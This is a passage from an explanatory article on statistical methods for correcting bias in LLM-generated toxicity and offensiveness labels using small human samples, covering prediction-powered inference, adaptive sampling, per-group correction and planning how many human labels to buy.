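Non-binary people provided fewer toxicity labels than would be expected from the study's main design. The 97 non-binary participants gave an average of 15.2 direct labels per comment, compared with about 55 for women and men. The models' errors were slightly higher for non-binary people, and the smaller panel could explain some or all of that difference.

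A model would be most convenient for estimating the judgments of groups that are hard to recruit. Researchers have the least evidence about these groups, because they need ratings from members to measure the model's error. *ModelCitizens* (2025), which collects toxicity ratings from the groups that posts target, covers eight of the 13 groups in its source dataset, partly because Prolific had plenty of members from those eight.

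### Telling two groups apart

A model can estimate each group's mean fairly well without capturing how the groups differ, for example by giving the same percentage for both groups on every comment. Amin and colleagues therefore calculated the gap between two groups on each comment and correlated the estimated gaps with the real ones.

| Groups compared | People estimating their own group | Selected models |
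|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.27 | GPT-5.1 with medium reasoning, 0.34 |
| Men and non-binary people | 0.31 | Qwen3 32B with reasoning, 0.07; DeepSeek-R1 32B, 0.05 |

People and the best models showed no statistically significant difference in predicting the gaps between women's and men's labels. People did better than most of the 19 models at predicting the gaps between men and non-binary people, and only GPT-5.1 with low or medium reasoning came close. Neither people nor models could predict the gaps between women and non-binary people, probably because those groups' labels hardly differed.

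The human advantage is plausible but not firmly established. The p-values for the clearest differences were between 0.02 and 0.03, and chance alone would produce about one value below 0.05 among 19 models. All the comparisons used the same human estimates, so if those participants happened to estimate unusually well, every model would look worse by comparison. Still, a researcher who wants to study differences between groups should test those differences directly, because a low error for each group doesn't show that the estimated differences are accurate.

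### What an accurate mean leaves out

With yes/no labels, the group mean shows what share of women object to a comment, but not whether those who object are mostly older or younger. With ratings, the mean shows even less, because very different sets of ratings can have the same average. Amin and colleagues collected five-level ratings but reduced them to "toxic" or "not toxic", so their result doesn't show whether models can predict how strongly people feel.

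Low variance also becomes a disadvantage when a researcher combines many texts. Suppose 60% of women would find each of 10,000 comments toxic, and the model always answers 75%. For any single comment, the model is more accurate than five women's labels. But if five different women label each comment, their errors mostly cancel, and the estimate for the full set will typically be off by about 0.2 percentage points, while the model's will still be off by 15. If several research teams use the same model, they will all make the same mistake, and their agreement may look like confirmation. Mehrotra and colleagues estimate each group's average rating over a whole set of texts, where a small human sample can help correct such a bias.

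Even an accurate estimate of a group's judgments gives the group no part in the decision. Amin and colleagues accept that in high-stakes cases, judgments by the people affected may matter more than statistical accuracy, and they recommend regular checks by people even where a model does well. Asking people directly can also be cheap. The non-binary participants who labelled comments for themselves each received $1.40 for 24 comments, so payments for all their labels totalled about $106. The researchers wanted more non-binary participants but couldn't find enough.

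## Correcting LLM labels with a small human sample

Many studies need only an accurate average, such as how offensive people over 50 find the comments on a forum, rather than the right label for every text. Averaging over many comments doesn't remove a model's consistent bias, but researchers can measure that bias with a few hundred human ratings and subtract it.

### Subtracting the average gap

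*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard version of this correction. The model labels every text, and people label a random sample of them. The researcher then corrects the model's overall average by the average difference between the model's labels and people's labels on that sample.

Suppose a model rates 10,000 comments from 1 (not offensive) to 5 (extremely offensive), and people rate a random 200 of them:

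| | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Model, all 10,000 comments | 2.10 |
| Model, the 200 sampled comments | 2.00 |
| People, the 200 sampled comments | 1.70 |

On the sample, the model's average rating is 0.30 too high, so the corrected estimate is 2.10 − 0.30 = 1.80. This is 0.10 above the human average because the model rated the sampled comments 0.10 lower on average than the full set. The sampled comments are probably a little milder than usual, so the human average is probably a little low as an estimate for the full set.

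In general, the estimate is

(1/N) Σ f(x) − (1/n) Σ (f(x) − y),

where f(x) is the model's rating of a text and y is a person's. The first sum covers all N texts and the second covers the n texts that people rated. The model's bias appears in both terms and cancels on average, whatever its size or direction. As Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge, survey statisticians already knew this calculation as the difference estimator.

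One human rating per text is enough here, as for any overall average, provided the raters come from the right population.

### The confidence interval

The 95% interval is the corrected estimate plus or minus

1.96 √(s²_gap / n + s²_model / N),

where s²_gap is the variance of the gaps on individual texts and s²_model is the variance of the model's ratings. Suppose the human and model ratings both have a standard deviation of 1, and the gaps have one of 0.7:

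| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model only | 2.10 | 2.08 to 2.12 |
| People only | 1.70 | 1.56 to 1.84 |
| Corrected | 1.80 | 1.70 to 1.90 |

The corrected interval is as narrow as one from about 390 human ratings. The model-only interval is much narrower, but it doesn't account for the model's bias and is probably far from the true value. The usual check on an interval is its coverage, the share of repeated trials in which it contains the true value. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage.

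A poor model can make the corrected interval wider than the human-only one. If the human and model ratings are equally spread out, this happens when their correlation is below 0.5. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by multiplying the model's contribution by a weight, λ. A useless model gets a weight near zero, which keeps the estimate close to the human average. In the example, the estimate becomes 1.70 + λ × (2.10 − 2.00), and the best weight is about 0.74, which gives 1.77.

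Correction is still needed when the model and people agree closely. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated comparisons in which there was no real difference. On rating scales, tests on uncorrected LLM scores produced the most false positives when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90 on several common measures, a range often described as "almost perfect". With yes/no labels, the false-positive rate could be 37% at a kappa of 0.81, when it should have been 5%. Agreement scores can stay high when an LLM judge slightly favours one side, for example by preferring longer responses, and a large sample makes even a slight preference statistically significant.

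### Why the sampling probabilities must be known

Suppose a fifth of the comments are sarcastic. The model rates those 1.10 too high and the others 0.10 too high, so its average error is 0.30. A researcher who thinks sarcastic comments are more worth checking might make them half of the human sample. The average error on the sample would then be 0.60, and the corrected estimate would be 1.50 instead of 1.80.

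Oversampling sarcastic comments is fine if the researcher decides each comment's chance of selection in advance and accounts for it afterwards. The estimator in Zrnic and Candès (2024), *Active Statistical Inference*, does this by dividing each correction by that chance, π:

(1/N) Σ [f(x) + (y − f(x)) × ξ/π],

where ξ is 1 if a person rated the text and 0 otherwise. A comment with a 5% chance of selection enters the sample one time in twenty, and its correction counts twenty times when it does, so the estimate is right on average. If every text has the same chance, this is essentially the ordinary correction.

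The formula fails if some texts had no chance of selection, because the sample cannot represent them. It also fails if annotators chose which comments to rate, because π is then unknown.

### One estimate per group

The model's error can differ between groups of people as well as between texts. If the model's average rating of 2.10 is 0.40 too high for women and 0.20 too high for men, the corrected averages are 1.70 for women and 1.90 for men, even though the model gave each comment only one rating.

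A random sample may contain very few people from a small group, which makes that group's correction unreliable. Mehrotra and colleagues propose buying more ratings from the groups that the model predicts worst, a method they call perspective-driven inference. They tested it on sets of about 1,000 existing ratings from POPQUORN, with a budget of 200:

1. The model rates every text.
2. The researcher collects 100 human ratings, chosen uniformly at random.
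3. A small predictor learns from these how large the model's squared error tends to be for raters with particular demographic traits.
4. The researcher collects the other 100 ratings in three batches, favouring raters for whom the predicted error is large.
5. Within each group, the researcher weights the ratings to undo the unequal sampling, applies the tuned correction, and calculates an interval by bootstrapping.

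In step 4, the chance of collecting rating i is roughly

πᵢ = 0.9 × c × êᵢ + 0.1 × u,

where êᵢ is the predicted squared error, c scales the chances to fit the budget, and u is the chance under uniform sampling. The last term ensures that no group's chance falls to zero. Before this smoothing, a group with four times the squared error is sampled at four times the rate. The best rule for a single overall average uses the square root of the expected squared error, as Zrnic and Candès show, so it would sample that group at only twice the rate.

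These are the results for GPT-5.2 on offensiveness, from 20 trials. The errors are in percentage points, and the averages are over three age groups:

| Method | Average coverage | Average error | Coverage, over 50 | Error, over 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model only, plain prompt | 12% | 20.11 | 15% | 27.90 |
| Model only, persona prompt | 13% | 19.68 | 15% | 28.40 |
| Model only, with examples | 53% | 14.21 | 35% | 24.54 |
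| Corrected, uniform sampling | 95% | 3.86 | 90% | 5.64 |
| Corrected, adaptive sampling | 95% | 6.04 | 95% | 5.24 |

With 200 human ratings, correction cut the average error here to less than half that of the best prompt and brought coverage to the intended level. Correction helped much less on politeness, where GPT-5.2 was already more accurate. The average error there was 7.0 to 7.5 points for the model alone, 6.4 after correction with uniform sampling, and 7.1 after correction with adaptive sampling.

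The evidence for adaptive sampling is weak. With 20 trials, the difference between 90% and 95% coverage for people over 50 is a single trial, and a 0.4-point gap in error could easily be chance. The increase in error for people aged 18 to 34, from 2.38 to 7.31 points, is less likely to be chance. They supplied almost as many ratings as before (an average of 85, compared with 87), so the increase is more likely to come from the noise added by unequal weights than from having fewer ratings.

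Adaptive sampling also added few ratings from people over 50, the group it was meant to help. They supplied 26 of the 200 ratings, compared with 22 under uniform sampling. A fixed quota of 67 ratings from each age group needs no predictor, and it would have reduced the sampling noise for people over 50 by around 40% while increasing it for the other two groups by about 15%.

Mehrotra and colleagues recommend first checking whether the model's error varies between groups. They found no significant variation in any of three more datasets after correcting for the number of tests. They tried the method on the one with the largest gap, a sarcasm dataset, and got a similar result. Error was slightly lower for Black raters (8.2 points against 8.7), but average error was higher (9.5 against 8.6).

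### Is adaptive sampling worth it?

Adaptive sampling has done better in some studies that choose between texts instead of groups. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues, 2024) asked an LLM how confident it was in each label, then had people label more of the texts where its confidence was low. This reduced the number of human labels needed by over 25% when labeling politeness, stance and media bias.

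*Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation* (Sfyraki and Wang, 2026) later reran an experiment from *Active Statistical Inference* on a post-election survey. Uniform sampling gave slightly narrower intervals than the original mixture of uniform and uncertainty-based sampling, and the pattern was similar on three other datasets.

In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) compared these methods with a simpler design. They sorted texts into ten bins by the model's score, sampled each bin in proportion to its size, and took a weighted average of the human labels. Adding the best possible linear correction to this design reduced the squared error by only another 1–5%, because the binning already used most of the information in the scores.

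Sampling some bins more heavily, based on the model's uncertainty, cut the squared error by as much as 50% in some cases and raised it by as much as 72% in others. In the worst case, the model was almost certain that every answer in the top bin was good, so the sampling rule cut that bin's human labels from 25 to five, but people approved of only 77% of the answers in that bin. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) offers some protection against this by mixing in more uniform sampling when the uncertainty scores are less reliable.

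The sensible default is therefore to sample at random within each group, with quotas fixed in advance. Adaptive sampling makes sense when earlier data give good evidence of where the model goes wrong.

### What the correction can't fix

The correction applies to totals and averages, not to the labels on individual texts, so it doesn't help a moderator decide about one comment or a developer train a classifier on the model's labels.

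The correction also needs human raters from every group in the results. Without raters over 50, a researcher would have to apply the correction for younger people to the older group. With the plain prompt, GPT-5.2's average error on offensiveness was 14 points for people aged 18 to 34 and 28 points for people over 50. If both errors were in the same direction, the younger group's correction would leave the older group's estimate about 14 points off. As with weighting, the raters must also resemble the rest of their group.

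### Deciding how many human labels to buy

The number depends on how precise the estimate must be and how well the model predicts individual ratings. Let n* be the number of labels a study without a model would need, and ρ² the squared correlation between the model's labels and people's. If the model labels N texts, the number of human labels needed is

n = n* (1 − ρ²) / (1 − n*ρ²/N).

This rearranges a formula in Kim (2026), *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*. In Kim's example, n* is 200, ρ² is 0.7 and the model labels 2,000 items, so 65 human labels are enough. Labelling more items with the model can't reduce the human labels needed below 60 (200 × 0.3).

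To estimate the share of a group that finds comments offensive to within 5 points, a study without a model needs up to 385 labels. With a model that labels 10,000 comments, the requirement falls as follows:

| ρ² | Human labels needed per group |
|---|---|
| 0 | 385 |
| 0.2 | 310 |
| 0.4 | 235 |
| 0.7 | 119 |

Arawjo considers a model worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4, and not when it is below 0.2. A ρ² of 0.4 is hard to reach on contested texts. If the ratings of two random members of a group have a correlation of 0.3, a model that predicted the group's exact average for every text would still have a ρ² of only 0.3 with individual ratings. Correction therefore saves the fewest human ratings on the texts people disagree about most.

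A researcher can plan the purchase like this:

1. List the groups to report on and choose a margin of error, h, for each.
2. Calculate n* = (1.96 s / h)² for each group, where s is the standard deviation of people's labels. For a yes/no label, s is at most 0.5. To estimate the difference between two groups to within the same margin, double the number for each group. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the exact version for groups that the model predicts unequally well.
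3. Estimate ρ² for each group from a pilot and use a cautious value. With 30 pilot labels, an estimate of 0.5 is compatible with anything from about 0.2 to 0.7. Texts used to improve the prompt must stay out of the final sample, or the model's error will look too small.
4. Calculate n for each group and raise it to 30 if it is lower. Arawjo recommends that minimum and reports no corrected statistics below 15, because the correction is unstable with so few labels. Thirty labels won't give a precise estimate: even with a ρ² of 0.5, the margin could be 13 points.
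5. Draw the texts at random for each group, and record every selection probability.
6. Buy the planned number before looking at the interval. Ordinary intervals lose their guarantee if the researcher keeps checking and stops when the result looks good enough. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, provide intervals that remain valid under repeated checking. On preferences between chatbots, their method needed about 870 human labels to estimate a share to within 5 points, so this flexibility costs far more labels than a fixed plan.
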